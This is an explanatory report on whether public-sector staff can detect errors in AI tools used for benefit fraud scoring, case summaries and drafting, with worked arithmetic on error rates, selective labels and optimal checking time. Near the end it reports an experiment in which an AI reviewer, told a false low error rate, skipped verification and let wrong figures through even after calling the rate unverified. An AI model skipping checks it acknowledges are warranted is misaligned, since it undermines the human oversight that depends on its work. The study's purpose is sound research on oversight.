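# Whether public staff can check that the AI systems assisting them work correctly

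## What staff are asked to check, and what a check needs

An assistive system is software that gives staff a score, summary, search result, draft or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Public bodies use such systems to look for benefit fraud, condense long case files, find the right paragraph of policy and write up meetings. Each item the software produces, such as a score or summary, is an output. Outputs are sometimes wrong. It is easier to establish that a person makes the decision, which is the usual response to this concern, than to establish whether that person can tell a wrong output from a right one.

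Departments now say almost routinely that an official makes the final decision. European data protection law has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing since a 1995 directive, and having an official make the final decision takes a system outside that restriction, at least on paper. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the British benefits system, calls human decision the "ultimate safeguard" in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of one of its fraud models. In November 2026, DWP was testing another model, which selects claims for review under Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Staff will again make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

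Some people think trained staff catch errors that machines miss, but others think this safeguard exists mostly in name, as the scholar Ben Green argued in a 2022 critique of oversight policies.

One argument for having staff check AI systems is that they may have information the systems lack. In the child protection field experiment that *Better Together?* (2025) describes, the developers of a risk score could not use the text of incoming referrals because it never reached the state's servers, so a social worker who read the referral knew things that the score could not reflect. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. At a Washington summit in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the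 US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, while an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection defended the practice, as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

### Six kinds of system and how they go wrong

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes by how they work internally. The classes range from hand-written rules, through models that learn from data (only some of which experts can inspect), to general-purpose language models and agents. For staff who have to check a system, what it gives them matters at least as much as how it works, and this output takes roughly six forms.

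**Risk scores.** DWP's fraud model estimates the probability that a request for an advance, money paid before the first Universal Credit payment arrives, is fraudulent. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, describes the procedure. High-risk requests go to an employee, mixed with a control group of other requests. The employee is not shown the risk rating or told that the model made the referral. The model can err by flagging an honest claimant or by passing a fraudulent request. The employee can correct only the first error, since a request that no control flags is approved automatically. A score is also hard to check because it contains no statement that a reader could find false.

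**Rule-based eligibility advice.** *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes caseworkers in a Dutch municipality who use a tool called Avola when they judge whether someone qualifies for welfare. The typical error in this kind of software is a rule that a programmer coded wrongly. The error recurs in every case that meets the same condition, so it looks like consistency. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California, whose failures typically came from incorrect code or software that distorted policy. A rule coded as intended can also do harm, and Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of one that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment and so excludes women on maternity leave.

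**Case summaries.** The Home Office has used AI to summarise asylum interviews since April 2026. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults in the UK, now gives its caseworkers an AI summary with every referral that arrives through its online portal. Each point in the summary cites the evidence, which helps a caseworker catch statements that the file does not support. It is worse when the summary leaves out something that matters. The DBS tool's automated checks compare the summary only with the passages that the software retrieved. Illingworth (2026) points out in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that if the software never retrieved a page, the summary can pass every check and all its citations can still lead to the right place.

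**Policy search.** Since July 2025 every Home Office caseworker who decides asylum claims has had a tool that answers questions about policy, according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found no quality control on the text the tool generates. A bad answer reads like policy but misstates it, or relies on a passage that does not apply to the case. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which served business owners rather than officials, made such an error when it suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

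**Drafted letters and notes.** British councils use automatic minute-taking and Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, to write up meetings and prepare text. The likely errors are fluent sentences that nobody said or that change the meaning of what somebody did say, and a reader who was not in the room has little means of detecting them. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports an interviewee's account of a social worker who had Copilot summarise an assessment and found that it "called out something completely different". The interviewee said the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read the summary.

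**Multi-step agents** carry out a chain of actions on their own. Rystrøm and colleagues give Estonia's Bürokratt as an early example, though it serves citizens more than staff. Its developers are turning it from a hand-coded chatbot into one that looks up information across the state's databases. Rojas wants agents at the Agriculture Department to "do the work, and then report back to us". If an agent picks the wrong record early on, every later step can follow correctly from that record, and the final report will look in order. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that oversight of agents has to happen while the system runs, because judging the final result comes too late.

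### Checking an output and checking the system

In an output check, a reviewer opens the file and decides whether one output, such as a summary, is right. The reviewer may be the caseworker or a separate quality assessor. A system check uses many outputs to find how often the system is wrong and for whom. Public bodies tend to offer the output check as their safeguard, but one caseworker's output checks don't add up to a system check, however many there are and however experienced the caseworker is.

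About 16 DBS caseworkers share some 1,200 referrals a month, or roughly 17 a week each, so 20 cases a week is a realistic load. Suppose a tool gets 2% of cases wrong and the caseworker spots every error, which is a generous assumption. Two weeks in three would contain no errors. In a month of 80 cases, the chance of exactly one error would be 32%. If the tool got only 1% of cases wrong, that chance would be 36%. A caseworker who finds one error in a month can therefore hardly tell which of the two tools they have. They could tell more from a year of 1,000 cases, provided that they recorded every error and that the software, the rules and the mix of cases all stayed the same.

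Differences between groups are even harder to notice. Suppose one applicant in ten belongs to a group for which the tool fails 4% of the time instead of 2%. The caseworker will meet about 100 of them in a year and see four errors instead of two. But chance alone would produce four or more errors in about one year out of seven, even at the 2% rate.

DWP found a pattern of this sort only by comparing results across the advances its model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. It compared each age group with claimants aged 35 to 44. The model flagged people under 35 more often, and those referrals were more often right. It also flagged other age groups more often, but those referrals were less often right, and DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff were no more likely to turn them down.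 DWP judged it reasonable to keep using the model and said it would retrain it. The staff who handled the referrals could not have seen any of this, because they don't know which referrals came from the model.

DWP's count treats a referral as correct if a member of staff then refused the payment, so any mistakes by staff also affect the measure of the model. Age was the only legally protected characteristic for which DWP had enough data, so it did not examine race or disability.

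A system check also cannot replace an output check. Knowing that a tool is right 98% of the time does not help an applicant whose summary left out a crucial page.

### What any check needs

A check of either one output or the whole system needs a reference standard for judging whether the output is right, such as a source document, a rule, a later outcome or an expert's judgement. The reviewer also needs access to the evidence, enough time and skill to find the error, and the power to act on it. EDPS uses a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, who ask for a means of intervening, relevant information, the agency to override and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is trying to prevent harm. Their list concerns oversight in general, but a list for finding errors must also include a reference standard and enough time.

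Any of the four requirements can be unmet even when the others are met. The social workers in *Better Together?* had the referral, had training, and discussed each case until they agreed. The tool gave them a number predicting whether a child would be removed from home. They had nothing to compare that number with when they made their decision, because the event it predicted was still in the future.

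In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set school grades. The Royal Statistical Society had the skill to help review it and offered to do so, but lacked access. According to the EDPS, the Society was met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records with welfare records and sent out debt notices, staff lacked time. They had the power and the understanding to override the system, at least in theory, but managers set targets for volume and many notices went out without proper review. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence.

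Some employment advisers in Poland lacked the power to act on their checks. They could formally change the category that an algorithm gave a job seeker, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The advisers also had heavy workloads and little training, so lack of power was not the only obstacle, but a manager's ban would have been enough by itself to stop them. People Lyu and colleagues interviewed about services for children with special educational needs described a similar "liability mismatch" between those formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to do anything about it.

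Even when all four conditions for a successful check are met, a reviewer may still miss the error because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output and overlook evidence that it is wrong. It therefore helps to have a way to express how often checks succeed.

### Counting what gets through

Three quantities do most of the work. The error rate, *q*, is the share of outputs that contain an error that matters. The detection rate, *s*, is the chance that a reviewer finds an error that is there. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that a reviewer rejects an output that is right. An error that passes review is an escaped error, and as a share of all outputs these come to

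*q*(1 − *s*).

If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, *q* is 5%. Reviewers who find 70% of the errors catch 35 and miss 15, which is 1.5% of all outputs. With a false alarm rate *f* of 2%, they also reject 19 of the 950 correct outputs, and somebody has to redo that work or, worse, a claimant loses out. Judging reviewers by *s* alone would be a mistake, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate.

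A person's *s* can also vary. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding a defect rises with the minutes spent looking, so the same caseworker will have a higher *s* on a quiet day than on a busy one.

In ordinary work an office sees only the errors that its staff found, and that number depends on both *q* and *s*. The 35 errors in the example could also have come from a better tool with 35 wrong outputs and reviewers who found them all, or from a worse tool with 350 wrong outputs and reviewers who found one in ten and missed the other 315. In July 2026 a member of the US Congress, Nikki Budzinski, said that some staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs had reported incorrect information from the technology that helps them process claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). If those reports are accurate,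 *q* and *s* are both above zero, but the department would have to measure how large each one is.

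## What an output can be checked against

An office must choose a reference standard before it can measure its error rate or detection rate. Standards differ in how firmly they settle a disagreement between a reviewer and a colleague about whether an output is right. A source document settles it most firmly, followed by a rule, a later outcome and an expert's judgement.

### Source documents

A reviewer can check a case summary by comparing each statement with the passage it came from. If the summary dates an incident to May and the referral gives March, the reviewer can show within a minute that the summary doesn't match its source.

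Omissions are much harder to find than false statements. Suppose a referral runs to 60 pages and its summary makes 12 statements, each with a citation. At a minute per citation, the reviewer can check them all in 12 minutes, but those checks won't reveal that the summary leaves out an earlier allegation mentioned on page 41. Because an omission gives the reviewer nothing to look up, they must already know what should be there, either from experience of similar referrals or from reading the whole file. At two minutes a page, reading the file would take two hours, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

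An omission is also harder to prove. Page 41 shows that somebody made an earlier allegation, but not that the allegation belonged in the summary. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so deciding whether a missing fact matters takes a rule or an expert.

Researchers can find omissions systematically if they first list what each file contains. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* describes such a comparison, though people, not software, wrote the condensed version. Child protection workers in Washington State had written notes on each family and rated its risks on a standard form. An earlier project had coded the notes from 2,000 cases by risk, so the researchers could look for each risk on the form. The form recorded "no risk" in 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, 27% where they described economic hardship, and 25% where they described medical evidence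 of sexual abuse. Some mismatches may have good explanations, since a worker could have completed the two records at different times or judged that a protective parent had removed the danger. But a reviewer who saw only the form would have had no reason to suspect an omission.

Errors in the source itself stay invisible. If an interpreter mistranslates an answer, a summary that faithfully repeats the transcript will pass.

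### Rules

A reviewer can check a benefit award against the law, even though there is no original to compare it with. Legislation fixes who is eligible and how to calculate the amount, so the reviewer can redo the calculation. Working from the regulations is safer than using the same software, which would repeat any coding mistake.

The weak point is the facts that go into the calculation. DWP relies on claimants to report their circumstances, and an award can follow every regulation and still be wrong because the claimant did not mention a partner or savings. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), an audit for Parliament, says that DWP overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in 2025-26. It attributes £6.8 billion to fraud, £2.0 billion to claimants' mistakes and £1.1 billion to officials' errors. A reviewer who recalculated every award from the facts on record would therefore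 have found roughly a ninth of the overpayments by value, and would have needed new evidence to find the rest.

DWP gathers such evidence in Targeted Case Review, a programme that rechecks existing Universal Credit claims. The claimant has two weeks to send documents. An agent then studies them and interviews the claimant by phone. Agents completed about one review each per working day in 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). An outside contractor reviewed nearly 155,000 cases for about £42 million, or roughly £270 each.

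Even when the rule and the facts are known, people can disagree about what went wrong. Claimants sometimes misreport income from another benefit that DWP pays. DWP counts some of these cases as the claimant's error. The National Audit Office has argued since 2018-19 that they are official errors, because DWP already holds the correct figure.

A check against the rules can also pass an award that is lower than the claimant could have received. In 2025-26 claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion because of their own mistakes. The auditor treats the lower payments as regular because claimants have no legal right to the higher amount until they report the relevant facts.

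### Later outcomes

A reviewer has to wait for the outcome to check a prediction of fraud or harm, and even then a single case is weak evidence. If a score gives a child a 30% risk of harm and no harm follows, the score may still have been accurate. Reviewers need many such cases to see whether harm follows about 30% of the time, so outcomes are more useful for system checks than for output checks. Staff can also change the outcome by acting on the prediction. If social workers move the child to safety, nobody learns whether the child would otherwise have been harmed.

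Another difficulty is that staff learn the outcome only for the cases they acted on, which is called the selective labels problem. For example, a model scores every claim, and staff investigate those with high scores and record whether each was correct. They do not open the others, so those claims get no label and the records do not show which of them were wrong.

Two hypothetical offices have 10,000 claims each. In both, a model picks 1,000 claims for review, and staff find that 300 of them are wrong. The staff miss no errors in the claims they open.

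| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims picked for review | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Picked claims that are wrong | 300 | 300 |
| Claims not picked | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Unpicked claims that are wrong | 450 | 3,150 |
| Share of all wrong claims that the model found | 40% | 9% |

The two offices have identical records, each with a hit rate of 30%. In office A, only 5% of the unpicked claims are wrong, so the model helps a great deal. In office B, 35% of them are wrong, so staff would have found more errors by picking claims at random. Staff could not discover this difference from the 1,000 reviewed claims, however carefully they checked them.

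Staff could quickly estimate how many wrong claims the model missed by checking a random sample of the unpicked claims. If each office opened 400 of them, staff could expect to find about 20 wrong claims in office A and 140 in office B. From its 20, office A could estimate that the model had missed between 260 and 640 wrong claims in total.

DWP's existing fraud model, which scores requests for Universal Credit advances, shows the same gap in real figures. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, saving less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* These figures count only the model's successes, and the amount of fraud that gets through is much less certain. DWP estimates all fraud and error on advances in 2024-25 at between zero and £60 million, and has no formal programme of random enquiries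 to measure it precisely, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of DWP's letter to MPs.

Selective labels can also affect what a model learns. DWP feeds review results back into the advances model. If the model never flags a certain type of fraud, reviews of the requests it flags will produce no examples of that type to learn from. The control group of other requests that DWP mixes in with the flagged ones is therefore useful for training as well as measurement.

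### DWP's test of a model that picks claims for review

DWP's test of November 2026 marks a recent change. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) reproduces a minister's answer from December 2024, which said that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select claims for Targeted Case Review. DWP used simple rules to select most of the claims and picked some at random to look for new types of error. By October 2025 it was developing four more machine learning models, according to the National Audit Office. One of them was to help detect and correct fraud and error in Universal Credit claims, and may be the model now under test.

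In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the rates. Four weeks later IBTimes UK reported the test. The answer and the test are compatible, because a Targeted Case Review checks whether a claim is correct and is not itself a fraud investigation. However, an agent who suspects fraud during a review passes the claim to the counter-fraud team, so a model that selects claims for review can indirectly lead to an investigation.

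DWP will need more than the new model's hit rate to judge it, as results from the existing programme show. In 2024-25 Targeted Case Review found errors in 20% of the claims it examined, compared with 24% in the random sample that DWP uses for its annual fraud and error statistics. Taken at face value, these figures mean that targeting found errors less often than random selection would have.

DWP told the National Audit Office that the two figures are not comparable, because the statistical exercise counts any error of 10p or more, while Targeted Case Review looks for larger ones. DWP also says that targeting raises the hit rate by about 12 percentage points. If that margin held in 2024-25, randomly selected claims reviewed in the same way would have had a hit rate of about 8%. Random selection could therefore have a hit rate of 24% or 8%, depending on how reviewers count errors, so the 20%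 from targeting could be worse or better than random.

A fair test therefore needs claims chosen at random during the same period and reviewed by the same staff to the same threshold. The staff should not know which claims the model picked. Comparing the new model with last year's results would not be enough, because claimants' circumstances and DWP's other controls change from year to year.

DWP already does something like this for advances. In 2024-25 it found its advances model to be about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomised control group, according to its fairness assessment. This is good evidence that the model does better than chance. But a threefold advantage could mean that 3% of the cases the model selects are fraudulent against 1% of random ones, or 60% against 20%. In the first case, 97 of every 100 people whose payment the model delays would be honest.

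The number of reviews a fair test needs depends on the question. If the new model's hit rate were 20% and the random rate 8%, about 130 reviews in each group would probably show the difference. Showing that the model is better than the rules it might replace would take many more. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a hit rate of 22% from one of 20%, DWP would need about 6,500 reviews for each method, with claims divided between the two at random. At the contractor's price, 6,500 reviews would cost around £1.8 million, which is affordable for a programme that completed 924,000 reviews in 2024-25. DWP should also compare the value of the errors each method finds, since a model could find fewer errors but larger ones.

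A random group also matters for fairness. Some protected groups make up a larger share of the people under review than of all Universal Credit claimants. DWP says this is because error rates in those groups are likely to be higher in some circumstances. Reviews of selected claims cannot confirm that explanation, because they contain no information about unselected claims. DWP's statistical sample could help, but for 2025-26 it covered only 3,998 Universal Credit claims, or 0.07% of the claimant population, according to DWP's *Background information and methodology note*. It would therefore include few cases from any small group.

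### Expert judgement

Some outputs can only be checked against what a competent person would conclude, such as judgements about whether an asylum seeker's account is credible, how much help a family needs, or whether a drafted letter is good enough. The quality scores that Home Office assessors give to asylum work also rest on this kind of judgement. Checking these outputs requires at least a second expert to work through the whole case, preferably before seeing the first answer, and it will not reveal mistakes that the experts share.

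Before an office treats experts as the standard, it should find out how often they agree. The simple percentage can mislead, because two people who say yes to almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given each one's share of yes answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

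Suppose two officers read the same 100 asylum claims. Both believe 45 claimants, both disbelieve 25, and each believes 15 whom the other does not, so they agree on 70% of cases. Each believes 60% of claimants, so by chance they would both believe the claimant in 36% of cases and both disbelieve the claimant in 16%, which makes *p*ₑ 52%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. Two other officers who each believe 90 claimants in 100 might agree on 86% of cases, but their kappa would be only 0.22 because they would agree on 82% by chance.

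Real officials can disagree more than this. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared the rates at which American immigration judges granted asylum. In the Miami court, one judge granted it to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The two judges decided different cases, so these rates don't directly measure agreement. But if their caseloads were alike, they would have agreed on at most 17% of applicants, and kappa could have been no higher than about 0.01. These judges were extremes, and most pairs would have agreed more often. Even so, a summary or recommendation that one of them found sound could easily have looked wrong to the other.

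Disagreement between experts limits what anyone can prove about a system's accuracy. Suppose two officers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *a* and make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree on 70% of cases, *a* is about 82%. A flawless system tested against one officer's answers will then score only about 82%, because every mistake by the officer counts against the system. A system that is right 95% of the time will score about 78% if its mistakes are unrelated to the officer's. An office can correct for its reviewers' mistakes if it knows how often they make them, but it cannot conclude from the raw score alone that either system is more than 82% accurate.

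A score above 82% would not be reassuring either, because the system could get one only by making some of the same mistakes as the officer. This might happen if its developers had trained it on the office's past decisions.

The same doubt applies to tests that treat one set of human answers as the truth. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. Each version matched the human coders' labels on 68% to 70% of the questions. On 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same topic, but it differed from the human label. The model may have made the same mistake eight times, or the question may have fitted two topics equally well. A question about the cost of school buses, for example, could belong under education or transport. A second, independent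 human coding would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Dropping the disputed cases makes the system look more accurate than it is. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight versions agreed, the main version's measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its labels had changed.

A better remedy is to ask more experts. If three officers, each right 82% of the time, judged every case independently and took a majority vote, they would be right about 91% of the time. That would raise the limit on what the test could show, but it would take three times as much staff time. The gain would be smaller if all three had learned the same misconception from the same training course.

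## What a check costs and how much checking is worth doing

Few offices could have three experts judge every case. In daily work a single reviewer checks each output, and somebody has to decide how long each check should take. Longer checks find more errors, but at ten minutes each, checking 1,000 outputs takes nearly 170 hours.

### Checking as a search

A reviewer who reads a summary for mistakes is searching for something that may not be there. The mathematics of such searches comes from the US Navy. In 1946 the mathematician Bernard Koopman wrote up its studies of how to find objects at sea, such as submarines or downed pilots, according to Engler's *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (1970). Engler divides the searcher's route into many short stretches and assumes a small chance of spotting the target on each, unaffected by earlier misses. The chance of missing the target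 on every stretch then shrinks exponentially as the route gets longer. Koopman's *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (1956) similarly treats separate "glimpses" as essentially independent trials.

*Counting the Bandages* applies this law to office work, with minutes in place of distance. Let κ be the average time a reviewer needs to find an error that is present. (This κ is a number of minutes and has nothing to do with Cohen's kappa.) After *V* minutes of checking, the detection rate is

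*s*(*V*) = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ).

If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. Each further 5 minutes finds 63% of the remaining errors, so the detection rate approaches 100% but never reaches it. Engler considers the assumption of random search conservative but realistic, because even a systematic search at sea goes off course and covers some water twice. A caseworker who loses their place and rereads a paragraph wastes effort in the same way.

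### How long to look

The best length for a check depends on what errors cost. Suppose an error takes *R* minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and costs *c* minutes later on if it escapes, counting everybody's time. With an error rate of *q*, a check of *V* minutes leads to an expected total, per output, of

*V* + *q*[*sR* + (1 − *s*)*c*] minutes.

To find the best *V*, consider whether one more moment of checking is worthwhile. After *V* minutes, the chance that the output contains an error the reviewer has not found is *q* exp(−*V*/κ). The reviewer finds such errors at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and each find saves *c* − *R* minutes. Another minute therefore pays for itself as long as

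(*q*/κ) exp(−*V*/κ)(*c* − *R*) > 1.

At the very start of the check, when *V* is zero, this condition becomes *q* > κ/(*c* − *R*). Call the right-hand side *q*†. If the error rate is below *q*†, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the reviewer should not check at all. If the error rate is above it, the reviewer should stop after

*V*\* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes.

*The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) sets out the equivalent rule for dividing search effort between areas of sea. In Engler's version, an area gets no search if the target is unlikely enough to be there.

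*Counting the Bandages* works through a case in which κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an escaped error takes up 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold *q*† is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the rule to tools with different error rates.

| Error rate | Best checking time per output | Detection rate | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Errors escaping per 1,000 outputs |
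|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| 1% | about 1 minute | 15% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 9% | about 12 minutes | 91% | 81.5 | 8.5 |
| 22% | about 16 minutes | 96% | 211.5 | 8.5 |

Checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so it rises slowly. A tool that is wrong 22% of the time makes more than twice as many errors as one that is wrong 9% of the time, but each output needs only four or five more minutes of checking.

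### When somebody else pays for the error

The calculation so far counts everyone's time, but only some of that time is the reviewer's. Suppose an error that gets past review still takes up 600 minutes. The reviewer spends 20 of them, perhaps correcting the file and having an awkward conversation with a manager. The claimant and the colleagues who handle the appeal spend the other 580. For a reviewer who considers only their own time, the threshold is now 5/(20 − 10), or 50%, so they will check nothing unless the tool is wrong more than half the time.

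With the tool that has a 9% error rate, a reviewer who skips the check loses an average of 1.8 minutes per output to escaped errors. A reviewer who checks for the recommended 12 minutes spends about 13 minutes per output on the check, the repairs and the few errors that still escape. Skipping the check therefore saves the reviewer 11 minutes but takes about 47 minutes from everyone else. It also lets through 90 errors per 1,000 outputs, compared with 8 or 9 when the reviewer does the recommended check.

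Checking this tool would be worthwhile for the reviewer only if their share exceeded 66 minutes. If their share were below 10 minutes, the time a repair takes, the reviewer would be worse off finding an error than missing it.

Few caseworkers are this selfish. Many care about the claimant or their own professional standing, which has the same effect as bearing more of the harm themselves. But who bears the harm matters a great deal in public services, because the person who suffers most from an error often has no part in the check. A claimant whose award is too low loses money every month, and the office loses nothing unless the claimant notices and complains. An overpayment comes out of the department's budget. So a department that estimated *c* from its own accounts would look harder for overpayments than for underpayments, even with conscientious reviewers. The harm from some errors, such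 as wrongly refusing someone asylum, can't sensibly be measured in minutes.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same conflict between a worker and an institution. The worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, and how hard to check the result. The institution gains more from success than the worker does and bears less of the effort. In the basic model, the worker delegates fully or not at all. Depending on their skills and the tool, they work by hand, delegate and check, or delegate without checking. A slightly better tool can lead a worker who is poor at checking to switch from doing the task by hand to passing on AI output without checking it. If the tool is still less accurate than the worker was, quality falls. These results hold even when the worker is unbiased and judges the tool correctly.

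To illustrate their model, Huang and colleagues fit it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 cases entirely right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14. Using the AI cut the clinician's time by about a third. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician found only about 9% of the AI's errors. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, so the example is weak evidence that the model is correct, but it shows how an institution could apply the model to its own records.

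Huang and colleagues also consider remedies. An institution can share some of what it gains from correct work with the worker, though a fixed bonus affects workers differently depending on their skills. Where it can observe checking, it can reward checking directly, which leads more workers to check in the model. This is difficult in an office because software can easily record how long a file was open, but not whether anyone read it.

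### Better tools and misplaced trust

In the table, 8.5 errors escape per 1,000 outputs whether the tool is wrong 1%, 9% or 22% of the time. A reviewer who follows the rule checks a better tool less, and always stops when the chance of an unfound error has fallen to 0.85%. Replacing the 22% tool with the 9% tool therefore saves time but doesn't reduce escaped errors, so a department that buys a better model to make fewer wrong decisions may make just as many. Escaped errors fall only once the tool's error rate drops below 0.85%, when the reviewer stops checking altogether.

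Faster checking, by contrast, reduces escaped errors. If κ fell from 5 minutes to 1, perhaps because the tool linked each statement to its source passage, the threshold would fall to 0.17%. Fewer than 2 errors per 1,000 outputs would escape, and the best check for the 9% tool would take 4 minutes instead of 12.

An office could also keep the checking time fixed when it changes tools. At 12 minutes per output, checkers would miss about 20 errors per 1,000 outputs from the 22% tool and 8 from the 9% tool. Accuracy would improve, but the office would save almost no checking time, which may not suit managers who bought the tool to clear a backlog.

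Trusting a tool too much can make the work slower overall. Suppose the tool is wrong 9% of the time but the reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer checks each output for about 1 minute instead of 12, and misses 76 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 8.5. This saves nearly 12 minutes per output, but when the additional errors are also counted in minutes, the work is 29 minutes slower per output.

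Overestimating the error rate does less harm than underestimating it. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer believes 9%, the unnecessary checking wastes between 6 and 7 minutes per output. A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate should therefore err on the side of distrust, at least when missing an error is far worse than having to repair one. It is better to measure the error rate with a system check.

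### A test on AI reviewers

*Counting the Bandages* also reports an experiment that tested these predictions with AI models as the reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, checked drafts of a brief containing nine figures from company accounts. Some drafts contained a seeded error, which is an error planted to see whether reviewers find it. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

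When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. The model predicts a gradual increase, but the reviewer's checking rose in one jump. In 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up none in three reviews out of four. At 5% it looked up all nine in slightly more than half of reviews, and at 10% and above it did so in every review.

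In another arm, the instructions put the error rate of drafts at 3% when it was 30%. The reviewing model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the model knew the true rate. Under the time values in the instructions, the understated rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in escaped errors. Adding a warning to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

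The errors escaped only because the reviewer didn't look. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief.

Some of the checking in the experiment was also wasted. A smaller Claude model wrote 140 briefs and made no errors of its own. The reviewer, which had no information about the error rate, checked every line of 20 of these drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together took about three times as long as having the reviewer model write the brief itself.

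This small study tested one model as a reviewer and gave it explicit prices. For that model, the results support the prediction that too much trust leads to faster and worse work. The study could not test the prediction that the number of missed errors stays constant as the tool improves, because nine lookups were enough to find every seeded error. It also does not show how people behave.

### What the results depend on

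The formula for *V*\* assumes that each output has at most one error that matters, that repairs are always correct, and that the reviewer never rejects a correct output. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and decides in advance how long to check. Changing some of these assumptions makes little difference. If the reviewer stops at the first error instead of finishing the allotted time, the share of outputs with an escaped error is no longer constant, but it stays between 0.60% and 0.84% for error rates between 2% and 30%.

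The exponential law matters more. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but saw "definite drawbacks" in other uses, and worked out a method for any detection curve. In an office, the easy errors may all turn up in the first minute while the rest stay hidden for an hour. *Counting the Bandages* tries two other curves, under which checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate. Under any detection curve, though, too much trust still never makes the work slower or better, because a reviewer who expects fewer errors never has a reason to look longer.

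Omissions are the hardest case for the formula. A wrong date with a citation next to it might take an average of 5 minutes to find. An omission can take far longer, up to two hours in the 60-page referral discussed earlier. If κ is 60 minutes for omissions and an undetected one still results in a loss of ten hours, checking is worthwhile only when more than 10% of summaries omit something that matters. By this arithmetic, an office whose tool leaves out something important in 9% of summaries should not look for omissions. If each undetected omission resulted in a loss of 100 hours, the threshold would be 1%, and the same office should spend over two hours checking each summary for omissions.

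The answer therefore depends heavily on *c*, the quantity offices are least likely to have measured. *Counting the Bandages* does not measure it either. A department could start with the staff time spent on appeals and reopened cases, but it would also need to count what claimants lose, including those who never appeal.

### How people decide whether to check

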